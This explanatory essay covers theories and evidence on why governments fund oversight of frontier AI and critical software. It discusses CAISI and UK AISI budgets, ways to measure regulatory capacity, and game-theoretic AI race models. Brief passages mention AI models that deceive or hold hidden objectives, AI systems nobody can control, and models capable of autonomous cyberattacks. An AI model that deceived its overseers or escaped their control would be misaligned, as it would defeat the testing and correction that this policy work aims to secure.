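# What Leads Governments to Invest in Oversight of Advanced AI and Critical Software

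## What oversight capacity is and how investment in it can be measured

Government oversight of a technology means examining it and acting on what is found. The amount of oversight varies widely among dangerous technologies. Some have an inspection agency with a large budget, laboratories and the right to shut a plant. Others have only a short statute that nobody has the staff to apply, and some have no oversight at all.

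ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes two very different American cases. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. The federal office that tests new AI models had no permanent head in November 2026 and a budget of about $10 million a year. It had stopped publishing its research, and it depended on the voluntary cooperation of the companies whose models it tests. The gap could be due to cars' long head start, the number of people each technology has killed, or politics. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about what governments will do next with advanced AI and with critical software, meaning programs whose failure would damage something many people depend on, such as a power grid or a hospital.

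Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models that qualify change as AI improves, so an office that oversees frontier AI needs access to each new frontier model when its developer finishes it.

The American office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. According to NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, it is industry's main federal point of contact for such testing. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, but most writing about it uses CAISI.

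Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. It grew out of the 2023 Frontier AI Taskforce and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*.

### Money, staff, access and authority

Oversight capacity is a government's standing ability to examine a technology and act on what it finds. Improvised responses don't count. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, the White House put together a task force within days when Anthropic and OpenAI released models in 2026 that were markedly better at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. Such a task force may do good work, but each new one starts with very little.

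Oversight capacity has four components: money, expert staff, access to the systems themselves, and legal authority. Money is the most straightforward and pays for much of the rest. IFP estimates that one technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year including overhead, so $1 million a year pays for roughly three. It also expects senior researchers to want more than the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, so an agency can have money and still fail to hire them.

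Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, divides the capacity of an AI institution into technical infrastructure, such as computing power and test facilities, and the human expertise to interpret what it produces. Stix argues that a government without its own equipment may have to rely on outsiders to learn what AI can do, and that those outsiders can then shape the rules to suit themselves. Panels of external experts only partly solve this problem, because someone on the staff still has to know what to ask them.

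Stix describes a range of access for investigating bodies, from reading only what is public or what a firm chooses to hand over, to a legal right to everything, including internal documents and data. A body can have staff and a mission but still lack access. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is responsible for defending America's critical infrastructure, but according to IFP, it still did not have access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, one of the two models behind the White House's alarm, weeks after the model's release.

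Legal authority covers the power to demand information and the power to act on it by ordering a repair, blocking a release or levying a fine. A testing body can exist without a statute of its own. CAISI dates from 2023, but a bill to put it into law and authorise its funding did not clear the House Science Committee until June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

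A government can be strong in one of these components and have almost none of another. Suppose that a country with many dams passes a Floodgate Software Act, which bans running floodgate software without approval from a Floodgate Inspectorate and lets the inspectorate order any dam to switch to manual control. The next budget gives the inspectorate no money. Its only staff are two clerks on loan from the water ministry, who approve every application because neither can read code. Despite the strong law, the country still has no ability to examine floodgate software.

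A government can have the expertise to find a danger but lack the legal power to act on it. Suppose a country funds a laboratory of forty engineers to examine software but passes no law requiring operators to fix the faults they find. Dam operators submit their programs voluntarily, and the engineers discover a fault that could open every gate on a river at once. They report it to the operator, who thanks them but leaves the program unchanged.

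### Measures and what they leave out

Laws and formal powers do not guarantee the capacity to regulate. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) warns that a regulatory policy can be "on the books" with few resources behind it, and advises researchers to collect budget data as well as texts. Scott (2013), in *Evaluating the Performance and Accountability of Regulators*, points to the global financial crisis, which struck soon after many of the affected countries had reformed their financial regulators' powers and rules. The reformed regulators lacked the capacity to anticipate or prevent the crisis.

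The choice of measure can reverse a finding. In 2006, the economists La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer scored securities regulators across countries on formal qualities such as independence and investigative powers, and concluded that public enforcement did next to nothing for the growth of capital markets. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024) treats this result as the start of the academic debate. *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* (Jackson and Roe, 2009) measured budgets and staff instead, and found that public enforcement was associated with financial development. This doesn't prove that well-funded regulators build markets, since countries with large markets can also afford large regulators. Anyone assessing whether a government has invested in oversight therefore has reason to look at resources and powers separately and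 to distrust any single index of "regulation".

Five measures are within reach of an ordinary reader with a budget document and some patience.

The annual appropriation, the sum a legislature grants for the year, is easy to find and compare over time, but it leaves out money from other sources. IFP puts CAISI's working budget at about $15 million, 50% more than its appropriation, because of a loan from a federal technology fund. The appropriation is also a poor guide to one-off costs. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposal for a much larger CAISI, allows $67–155 million a year for operations and a further $155–275 million for setup, partly because the centre would need high-security computing facilities. An appropriation is also only permission to spend, so an increase adds little capacity if the agency cannot fill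 its posts.

A count of technical staff is a closer measure of what an agency can do. But it gives a new graduate the same weight as a leading researcher, so it can stay level while newcomers replace experienced staff. Staff on loan from another agency may also appear in both agencies' counts or in neither.

The number of inspections or evaluations completed is a measure of activity, but the work behind each one varies widely. A standard test that an evaluator can run on a model in an afternoon counts as one evaluation. So does an attempt to find out what the model can do at its best, which takes experiments with the software around it and, as IFP describes, reading hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem or stumbled on the answer. A new body may also spend its first years building tests, with few results to report, and outsiders have nothing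 to count if a body stops publishing. A high count can also consist largely of visits to well-run sites. The OECD recommends that inspectors go where the risk is highest, but it finds that over half of its member countries do not let enforcement authorities base their activities on risk criteria.

A checklist can record an agency's powers, including whether it can compel a developer to hand over information, whether it can enter premises or halt a deployment, and whether it needs a court's permission to do so. The answers come from statutes, so they are fairly reliable, but they don't show how the powers are used. A power that an agency has never exercised may have no effect, or firms may fear it enough to comply before the agency invokes it, and the checklist would record both cases the same way.

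The last measure is the ratio of the overseer's budget to what the regulated industry spends on the technology. Suppose an agency's budget doubles from $10 million to $20 million while the industry's spending rises from $1 billion to $4 billion. The ratio falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent even though the budget has doubled. For a fast-growing technology, the ratio is often less misleading than the budget alone, but it assumes that the work of oversight grows in step with industry spending. It may not, because one good test can be used on every model on the market. The ratio also depends on what counts as the industry's spending on the technology. Measures with other denominators have similar problems. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it devoted the same share of total government spending to AI evaluation as Britain does. The Associated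 Press compares the budgets directly and puts the British one at about eight times CAISI's $10 million, or some $80 million. The two figures are consistent only if the American government spends more than ten times as much as the British government, so they probably use different figures for the British budget.

Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, sorts such measures into inputs and activities (the rules a regulator adopts and the resources it deploys), the behaviour of the firms it regulates, and outcomes (changes in the problem the regulation is meant to solve). All five measures above belong in the first category. Whether inputs and activities change firms' behaviour, and whether that changes outcomes, has to be tested empirically. *Public enforcement of securities market rules* (Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann, 2014) followed the US Securities and Exchange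 Commission from shortly after the Second World War to 2010 and found that increases in its resources raised both its activity and firms' compliance. This links an input to behaviour for one well-established agency, but it doesn't show whether investors lost less money to fraud as a result.

Inputs are the right thing to measure when studying what leads governments to invest in oversight, because the investment is what needs explaining. Coglianese addresses a different question, whether regulation works, and holds that the best indicators of this are nearly always those that measure the ultimate problem. If we measured oversight by its outcomes, a fall in accidents would count as better oversight by definition, and no evidence could count against the claim that safer technology leads to more oversight.

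### What "safer" and "more oversight" can mean

The safer-systems expectation is that when a technology becomes safer, or when someone can show that it is safe, governments increase oversight in response. The rival expectation is that safety makes oversight seem unnecessary, so governments reduce it or never start.

Both are claims about cause, so "more" has to mean more than the government would have done had the technology stayed as dangerous as it was. A growing budget is not enough evidence, since the industry may simply have grown. Airliners are very safe and governments oversee them closely, but this doesn't help much either, because the same would be true if the oversight had made them safe. A fair test needs the safety to come first and the oversight afterwards, with some reason to think that the safety prompted the oversight.

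The term "safer" also needs a definition. Observed safety is a low rate of recorded harm in use, so it depends on someone keeping records and on enough use for harm to show. Verifiable safety is safety that an outsider can check by test, inspection or proof. An old bridge with no accidents and lost drawings has a good deal of observed safety but little verifiable safety. A new program with a mathematical proof that it meets its written specification has a good deal of verifiable safety but little observed safety, because it has hardly been used. Voluntary safeguards are precautions that developers take without a legal requirement, and they may or may not make anything safer. A company that promises to test its models before release but lets nobody see the tests has adopted a safeguard without adding anything an outsider can verify.

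Governments can respond in different ways as well. They can write more rules for developers. They can add capacity in the everyday sense of money, staff and access. Or they can give an agency more power to intervene, for instance to halt a deployment. (Strictly, that power is part of oversight capacity, as its legal component, but governments so often grant it without the resources, or the resources without it, that it needs separate treatment.)

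Three meanings of "safer" and three responses make nine pairs, and a finding about one pair may not apply to the others. If a legislature cuts its inspectors after ten years without an accident, that is evidence about observed safety and capacity, but it doesn't show whether the same legislature would let a regulator block products that fail a reliable new test for dangerous faults. The legislature could well do both, since a clean record removes a reason to inspect, while a good test makes inspection worth funding. Similarly, a government that copies a firm's voluntary safeguards into law but appoints nobody to check them has added rules without adding capacity. An advocate of the safer-systems expectation could count this as a success and a critic could count it as a failure, even if they agree on the facts.

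Evidence on these pairs comes in several kinds. Theories describe who gains from a regulator and who pays for it, and therefore which response to expect, but a consistent theory can be false, and rival theories often predict the same law. Case histories can establish the order of events and sometimes the reasons legislators gave at the time, but they are a skewed sample, because historians write much more about regulators that were created than about technologies that were never regulated. Statistical studies cover many countries or years and can show whether regulation is correlated with accidents or public trust. They leave the direction of cause open, and, as Jackson and Roe found, the result can depend on the measure. Experiments can establish the direction, because researchers decide at random who reads that a technology is safe, but they usually measure whether respondents want regulation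 rather than whether governments fund it. Surveys without random assignment measure the same wish and leave its cause uncertain. The record of software and AI oversight is the most directly relevant evidence, but for AI it is also the thinnest. It covers a few governments over a few years in which the models, the incidents and the people in office all changed together, so almost any rise or cut in a budget has several possible causes.

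## Theories of why governments create regulators

### Correcting market failure

The oldest explanation is that governments create regulators to prevent harms that buyers and sellers have no reason to prevent. The market failures in *General Theories of Regulation* (Den Hertog, 1998) include external effects, which are costs to people outside a transaction, and information problems, such as buyers who can't judge what they are buying. Critical software can involve both. A hospital can't easily check the code in the pumps it buys, and a failure in a power company's control program can cut off electricity to households that had no say in choosing the program.

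If this theory is right, oversight should rise and fall with uncorrected harm. We should see governments act when a dangerous technology spreads, fund the regulator in proportion to the damage it can prevent, and spend less if the danger falls for some other reason.

The legal scholar Richard Posner argued in *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974) that if governments regulate to correct market failures, regulation should be concentrated in industries with monopolies or large external effects. He reported that some fifteen years of research had found no such pattern. American governments controlled prices and entry in trucking, taxis and airlines, for example, where few economists saw a market failure. Because most of these examples concern prices and entry, they are weaker evidence against the theory as an explanation of safety inspection. His other objection applies to both price controls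 and safety inspection. Economists can explain how self-interested trading leads to efficient markets, but the market-failure theory doesn't similarly explain how a public need becomes a law. Self-interested voting may not produce efficient policy, because a voter may gain more from a policy that helps 51 per cent of people at a greater cost to the other 49.

### Courts that firms can subvert

Victims of a dangerous product can often sue, so a market failure doesn't by itself show that a country needs a regulator. The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer argue in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2003) that lawsuits control firms only while subverting the court, through bribery, political influence or expensive lawyers, costs a firm more than paying the damages. In their account, American firms grew so large in the late nineteenth century that subverting the courts became worthwhile,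 and regulators took over much of the courts' work.

Inspection is harder to subvert than liability for damages because it needs smaller penalties. Suppose a precaution costs a firm $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If the firm expects to pay only after a disaster, it will take the precaution when the damages exceed $100 million. An inspector who checks every year can get the same result with a fine of just over $1 million. The firm would spend up to $100 million to escape the damages, but it has little reason to spend more than the fine to corrupt the inspector.

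The theory predicts that regulators appear when firms become too powerful for the courts to control, and that regulators need enough money for regular inspections. It also implies that the advantage of inspections over lawsuits grows as accidents become rarer. If the precaution cut the chance of disaster from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, damages would have to exceed $1 billion to make it worthwhile for the firm. But rarer accidents also mean less total harm to prevent, which may leave too little reason for either. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that where officials are very easy to corrupt, a country may do best with neither inspections nor lawsuits.

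### Regulation for organised interests

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Firms lack the government's power to coerce, but an industry can profit from that power in four ways: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, and fixed prices. He expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over who can enter its market. His examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since Congress created it in 1938.

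Producers win these contests because they are few and each has a lot at stake. Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson's point that a small group can organise, lobby and pay for campaigns more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little (ProMarket, 2021).

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where trucks threatened the railways less because railway hauls were long. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. However, limits were also looser in states with better roads, as a government protecting its roads would also choose.

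Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) made Stigler's theory less one-sided. In Peltzman's model, politicians want votes from both producers and consumers, so they rarely give either side everything it wants. A disaster that angers consumers should move policy towards them for as long as the anger affects votes. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes Peltzman's later view that Stigler's 1971 account of the captured regulator is "overstated but highly provocative". Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article is now famous for the idea of "regulatory capture" but never uses the phrase.

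The interest-group theory predicts that governments will create a regulator when an organised group wants one, whether or not anyone has been hurt. It is less informative about budgets. An industry that wants protection from newcomers would presumably support funding for enough staff to process licences, but it has no reason to support funding for laboratories that might find faults in its products. If a government passed a large budget for independent testing over the industry's objections, that would therefore be evidence against the theory.

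### Firms that restrain themselves first

A firm can try to avoid regulation by restraining itself first. Egorov and Harstad (2015), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model this as a waiting game. At any moment the firm can restrain itself permanently or the government can regulate it, and either step ends the game. Both sides prefer self-restraint to public regulation, because it saves the government administrative costs and spares the firm paperwork. But the firm would most like to have neither, which is the worst outcome for the government.

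If the government expected the firm to act soon, it would wait. If the firm expected the government to wait forever, it would never act. In equilibrium, neither can predict exactly when the other will move, and each acts at a steady average rate that leaves the other indifferent between moving and waiting:

Firm's rate of self-regulation = *r*(*s* − *q*)/*q*

Government's rate of regulation = *rc*/*k*

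Here *r* is the yearly discount rate, *s* is the government's yearly benefit from a restrained firm, and *q* is the extra yearly cost to the government of public regulation. For the firm, *c* is the yearly cost of restraint and *k* is the extra yearly cost of having a regulator.

Suppose that *r* is 5 per cent, *s* is three times *q*, and *c* is twice *k*. Both rates are then 10 per cent a year, the average wait is five years, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If the government's administrative cost doubles, the firm's rate falls to 2.5 per cent and the government's stays the same. The average wait rises to eight years, and the chance that the game ends in public regulation rises from 50 to 80 per cent, because the firm takes advantage of the government's reluctance to pay for a regulator.

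The equations also imply that a disaster can make public regulation less likely. If a disaster doubles *s*, the benefit of restraint, and administrative costs return to their original level, the firm's rate rises to 25 per cent a year while the government's stays at 10. The wait for either to act gets shorter, but the chance of public regulation falls to about 29 per cent because the firm is more likely to move first.

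This depends on self-restraint being permanent and, administrative cost aside, as useful to the government as a regulator's work. Egorov and Harstad note that a firm unable to make a credible promise would face regulation immediately if the benefits exceeded the costs. So voluntary safeguards should hold off a regulator better when outsiders can verify them. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz use experiments to test whether modest private rules prevent stricter public ones.

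When the model includes activists, a boycott makes public regulation more likely if the government is ready to act. Years of boycotts over Nestlé's marketing of infant formula brought no credible voluntary action from the company, but India effectively banned its promotion of breast-milk substitutes in 2003. The published version, *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017), says the model's predictions fit a broader pattern of more self-regulation and activism in the United States and more public regulation in Europe. That is weak evidence because the two places differ in many other ways.

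### Disasters and public attention

Interests and market failures can last for decades, so they don't explain why a legislature acts in a particular year. The political scientist John Kingdon studied this timing by interviewing people who worked on American health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he describes three largely separate processes. Officials come to see a condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and elections and public mood change what politicians will support. Major change becomes likely when all three come together in a "policy window", often with help from someone who has been promoting a proposal for years.

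A disaster may therefore fail to produce a new agency if no one has already worked out a proposal, and an old proposal may pass after an event its author did not foresee. Policy windows also close quickly. A legislature can create an agency in one vote but must fund it every year, so Kingdon's account gives some reason to expect agencies with broad duties and too little money.

Disasters can open policy windows. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm concentrated in one place or group, and that the public and officials learn of at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that the severity of the harm did not by itself determine what followed. Scientists and engineers were organised and ready to press for new policy after earthquakes,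 but much less so after hurricanes. A software failure that stops work for an hour at each of a million businesses may do more damage than an oil spill, yet be a poor focusing event because the harm is so spread out.

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs describes how public attention to a problem rises and fades. Experts worry about a problem that the public ignores, until some event causes alarm and enthusiasm for solving it. People then learn what a solution would cost, and many lose interest or turn to a newer problem. Attention then stays low, with occasional revivals. Downs adds that the agencies created during the enthusiasm usually survive and often keep having some effect. Regulators should therefore be neglected more often than abolished during a long safe period.

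Posner reaches a similar conclusion without relying on public moods. Bargaining among legislators is slow, and adding legislators makes it slower. As their work grows, they delegate more to agencies and supervise each one less. An agency starts out with the legislature's full attention and loses it as other problems arise.

### Agencies that earn their own power

Some agencies keep growing after the public has lost interest. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter attributes this to reputation. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) examines American departments such as the Post Office and Agriculture, and *Reputation and Power* (2010) examines the Food and Drug Administration. He argues that an agency that becomes known for doing something valuable that nobody else can do gains supporters among professionals, businesses, journalists and voters. Politicians then find it politically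 damaging to refuse the agency's requests, and may give it powers that its own officials designed.

On this account, agencies gain power and money by demonstrating competence, sometimes years after they are created. A disaster helps an agency that warned of the danger but hurts one that approved the product. A long safe period helps an agency only if people credit it for the safety, so an overseer that doesn't publish its findings gives up one of its main ways of winning support. Similarly, Posner says that agencies compete every year for appropriations and that a reputation for economy and hard work gives them an advantage.

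Carpenter's theory is harder to test than it looks, because a good reputation brings an agency funding, and that funding pays for the work that builds its reputation. The theory also explains an agency's growth better than its creation, since a new agency has no track record yet.

### International rivalry

Governments may choose not to regulate a technology even when they accept that it is dangerous, because they fear that oversight will help a rival. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". In 2025, supporters of a proposed ten-year moratorium on American state AI laws argued that without it the country would lose to China, but Congress did not enact the moratorium.

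Abiri argues that the belief depends on three false assumptions. The first is that a faster country will keep its lead. He replies that AI capabilities spread quickly, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. The second is that regulation greatly slows innovation, whereas he holds that well-designed rules often help firms by reducing uncertainty. The third is that deregulation makes a country more secure. He thinks it makes a country less secure by weakening defences against cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that nobody can control.

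Much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, so it may not apply to AI. The narrow gap is a reason to doubt that speed produces a lasting lead, but a government that is only slightly ahead may also be more afraid of any delay. A false belief can still keep budgets down. Abiri thinks this one persists because it suits companies that want to avoid accountability and politicians who want a simple story. His explanation resembles Stigler's, except that here the organised interest wants less regulation.

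Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a more pessimistic result with a mathematical model. Two players, such as the United States and China, race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive tasks people can. The system is worth *V*, costs *I* to deploy, and has a probability *π* of being safe. If it is unsafe, each player suffers a loss *D*, whichever of them deployed it. The follower gets a share *S* of the value of a safe system. Their payoffs are:

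Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A player deploys once leading is worth at least as much as following. To find that point, Tan sets the two payoffs equal. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears on both sides, so it cancels. What remains is the value at which a player will deploy:

*V* = *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*π*]

The equation no longer includes the size of the catastrophe. Suppose that deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is 90 per cent, a catastrophe costs each player 1,000, and the winner takes everything, so that *S* is zero. A player will deploy once the system is worth about 11. If it counted its own expected loss from catastrophe, it would break even only at about 122. Between those values, it deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose more by letting the rival deploy.

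If a limited disaster, or "warning shot", persuades both players that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 2,000, the break-even value rises to about 233, but the players still deploy at 11. Tan concludes that a warning shot will do little to slow the race unless it changes the players' payoffs. One way to change them is to require the leader to post a large deposit, which it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. Only the leader can lose the deposit, so it doesn't cancel out. With a deposit of 500, the leader would deploy at about 67 instead of 11.

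Sharing the prize would also raise the threshold. Tan assumes that *S* is close to zero because the first country to get a safe AGI would dominate the other. If the follower kept 30 per cent of the value, the players would deploy at about 28, and if it kept half, neither would have any reason to go first. The winner-takes-all assumption therefore keeps the threshold low, but *D* cancels whenever the follower's share is below half, because both players suffer the same catastrophe.

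The cancellation also depends on the rival deploying an equally risky system if the player waits. If waiting led the rival to wait too, or gave it time to make its system safer, waiting would reduce the danger and *D* would stay in the calculation. In a 2025 RAND study that Tan discusses, Abraham, Kavner and Moon find that cooperation can be stable when the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan answers that their model describes a choice made before the race, while his describes a race already under way. Which model fits depends on whether governments can still influence each other's plans.

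In Tan's model, a player's confidence in its own safety makes the race worse. A player that thinks its system is safer than its rival's sees deploying first as a way to prevent the rival from causing a catastrophe, so a larger *D* makes it deploy sooner. Checking a rival's progress can ease the race while both sides are far from AGI, but can suddenly intensify it when one learns that the other is close.

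The model concerns deployment and does not include spending on oversight. A disaster could still lead a government to create a testing body, and Tan's proposed deposit would need one, since somebody has to certify that a system is safe. In the model, fear of a shared catastrophe does not slow the race by itself.

### Competition for scarce experts

Even a government that wants oversight has to compete for qualified staff with the firms it oversees. As a technology becomes more valuable, firms can offer higher salaries, while public pay scales change slowly. If the cost of a technical employee doubles, an agency's budget pays for half as many. The shortage may be worst after a disaster, when firms are also hiring people to make their products safer.

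Posner argues that an agency may attract able people despite low salaries, because working for a regulator often increases what an employee can later earn in industry. But employees have to leave to earn more, so an agency that relies on this prospect may recruit well and still have trouble keeping anyone long enough to lead difficult investigations.

### Predictions in three situations

Few of these writers considered all three situations in the table, so some entries extend their reasoning to cases they did not discuss.

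| Theory | After a disaster | After a long safe period | After industry asks for rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market failure | More oversight if the harm proves larger than expected | Less, unless oversight is keeping the harm low | No change unless the request reveals a real harm |
| Subverted courts (Glaeser and Shleifer) | Inspection, if powerful firms escape paying damages | Inspection keeps its advantage over lawsuits, but there is less harm to prevent | No change unless firms have outgrown the courts |
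| Organised interests (Stigler, Peltzman) | Gains for the public while its anger affects votes | Rules that protect established firms remain | A regulator with power to keep out competitors |
| Strategic self-regulation (Egorov and Harstad) | Faster self-restraint, which makes a public regulator less likely | Longer delay, or no regulation if the benefit falls below the cost | Unexpected, since firms prefer to restrain themselves |
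| Policy windows (Kingdon) | A new agency if a proposal and political support are ready | Little change unless an election opens a window | Easier politics, but officials must still see a problem |
| Focusing events (Birkland) | More attention, especially where an organised group is ready to use it | The problem drops down the agenda | Little change without an event |
| Attention cycle (Downs) | A burst of new agencies, then fading interest | Existing agencies survive with little attention | Action mainly while public interest is high |
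| Agency reputation (Carpenter) | More power for an agency that gave a warning, less for one that takes the blame | Steady support if the agency gets credit for the safety | More power if firms value the agency's approval |
| International rivalry (Abiri, Tan) | The race continues unless payoffs change | Continued pressure against rules that slow developers | Support mainly for rules that also bind rivals |
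| Scarce experts | Money arrives sooner than qualified staff | Experienced staff leave for industry | New powers with too few people to use them |

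## The argument that safer systems bring more oversight, and the argument that they bring less

Most theories of regulation explain how governments respond to harm, which suggests that safer technology gives them less reason to act. The argument that safer systems bring more oversight needs a cause that works in the other direction, and at least four are plausible: governments may be more willing to require a safeguard once it exists, safer systems may be used for more important work, they may be easier to inspect, and people may become less tolerant of accidents as they experience fewer of them.

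Safety can also reduce oversight in four ways. Officials can become complacent, firms' own precautions can replace rules, opponents of regulation can cite a good record, and campaigners may have no disaster to point to. The arguments that safety increases oversight rely mainly on verifiable safety, while the arguments that it reduces oversight rely mainly on observed safety, so both could be right about the same technology.

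### A safeguard that exists can be required

Legislatures are reluctant to require what nobody can supply. If no developer can show that its model is safe, a law requiring proof of safety is effectively a ban, and the whole industry will fight it. Once one developer has a working safeguard, the others can comply with the same law by paying to adopt it. That developer may even lobby for the law because it burdens rivals, as Stigler's theory would predict.

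*Affirmative safety* (2024) applies similar reasoning to "safe-by-design" AI, systems with formal guarantees based on mathematical or logical proofs. Such systems may take more time or money to build than ordinary ones, so if someone discovered how to build them, government might have to require them for models above some level of capability.

Whether governments require safer systems depends heavily on how much more they cost. Formal verification, for example, means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, a short paper from Atlas Computing, a nonprofit that promotes the method, cites a project in which verified code cost roughly twice as much as a comparable unverified system. A government might impose that cost on the software that shuts down a power station, but would be unlikely to impose it on a video game.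 If AI tools make proofs cheaper, a mandate becomes affordable for more kinds of software.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) made a related argument about rival countries. The paper was the founding thesis of a programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits, with proofs that quantify the remaining risk. Dalrymple argued that if scientists agreed this was feasible, countries that would otherwise race could find it rational to cooperate.

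His model has two players, who each choose between mainstream AI and a slower path that uses superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees. The slower path lasts *T* years and meanwhile yields a fraction *α*₀ of the economic value of unconstrained AI. After that, the full value becomes available. The fraction of the total value that the safe path keeps is:

*α* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*α*₀

Here *d* is the share of the total value that comes after the first *T* years, with later income discounted at 5.33 per cent a year. Dalrymple put current perceptions at 30 years and 3 per cent, which makes *α* about 23 per cent. At that level neither player wants to cooperate. He hoped that a successful programme would change perceptions to 13 years and 6 per cent, which makes *α* about 54 per cent. The game then becomes a "stag hunt", in which each player does best by cooperating if it expects the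 other to cooperate, and by racing if it expects the other to race. Between these two cases, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would gain from cooperation but each has a reason to defect.

A demonstration would therefore make cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. In Dalrymple's sensitivity analysis, a low enough chance of an accident from mainstream AI turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. So in this model, better safeguards help cooperation, but a belief that mainstream AI is already safe hurts it. In Tan's more pessimistic model, the fear of catastrophe cancels out, and the players have no safer design to choose.

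Dalrymple's argument is about the kind of AI that countries agree to build, and it doesn't predict that any of them will fund inspectors. He did envisage one form of oversight, a shared platform on which each party could check the certificates of the others' AI systems. But in the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. She still expects working examples to change what safety and governance specialists believe is achievable. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why the agency also stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the project. Frontier models had improved so fast that Dalrymple expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive anyway. The decision to stop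 is therefore little evidence of whether a successful demonstration would have brought countries together.

Governments also write requirements before anyone knows how to meet them. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) finds that laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence of properties, such as the absence of hidden objectives, that current tests can't establish. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires human overseers to "correctly interpret" a system's output but sets no standard of accuracy and no method of checking it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that policies on computing hardware likewise assume that controls are technically feasible without showing that they are. Governments therefore don't need a workable safeguard to write a rule, though they may need one to enforce it.

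Oversight can also lead to safer systems. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that developers should have to prove that a potentially harmful AI meets safety standards before deploying it, much as drug companies must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration. They expect this requirement to drive investment in safety research, as drug regulation drives investment in clinical trials. If they are right, a country with both good safeguards and strong oversight may have introduced the oversight first.

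### Safer systems do more important work

Sensible operators don't let an unreliable program run an electricity grid. Dalrymple expected gatekeepers to open safety-critical work to frontier AI, including electricity grids, clinical trials, supply chains and telecommunications networks. Each use would be less likely to go wrong, but there would be more uses, and a failure in some of them would do far more harm. Regulators already oversee some of this work, so an AI system used in a hospital or a power company may come under inspectors who had no reason to examine it before.

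A prediction by the AI researcher Matthew Barnett partly supports this route. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), he expected governments to adopt stricter and broader rules as AI became more capable and a larger part of people's lives. He gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035. He reasoned that people often plan ahead and listen to experts, that AI's abilities would grow visibly over years, and that people would naturally worry about its dangers.

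In Barnett's account, however, the stricter rules result from AI's importance and people's fear of losing control of it, not from its safety. He also expected regulators to adjust their policies if evidence accumulated that deception was hard to detect, which would be a response to danger. His prediction supports the argument that safer systems bring more oversight only if safety allows AI to become important.

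Barnett's evidence included President Biden's executive order on AI and the British AI safety summit, both in 2023. He thought, based on their timing, that impressive new language models were the main cause, rather than a special push by campaigners. One reader disagreed, replying that these actions did not "just happen" and that people in AI safety had worked extremely hard on them, so the lesson was to keep going. Another suggested China as a test, since worries about AI catastrophe had less influence there. China had regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in 2022, and the EU had drafted its AI Act before those worries became widespread. But the same reader thought such worries had clearly shaped parts of the American order.

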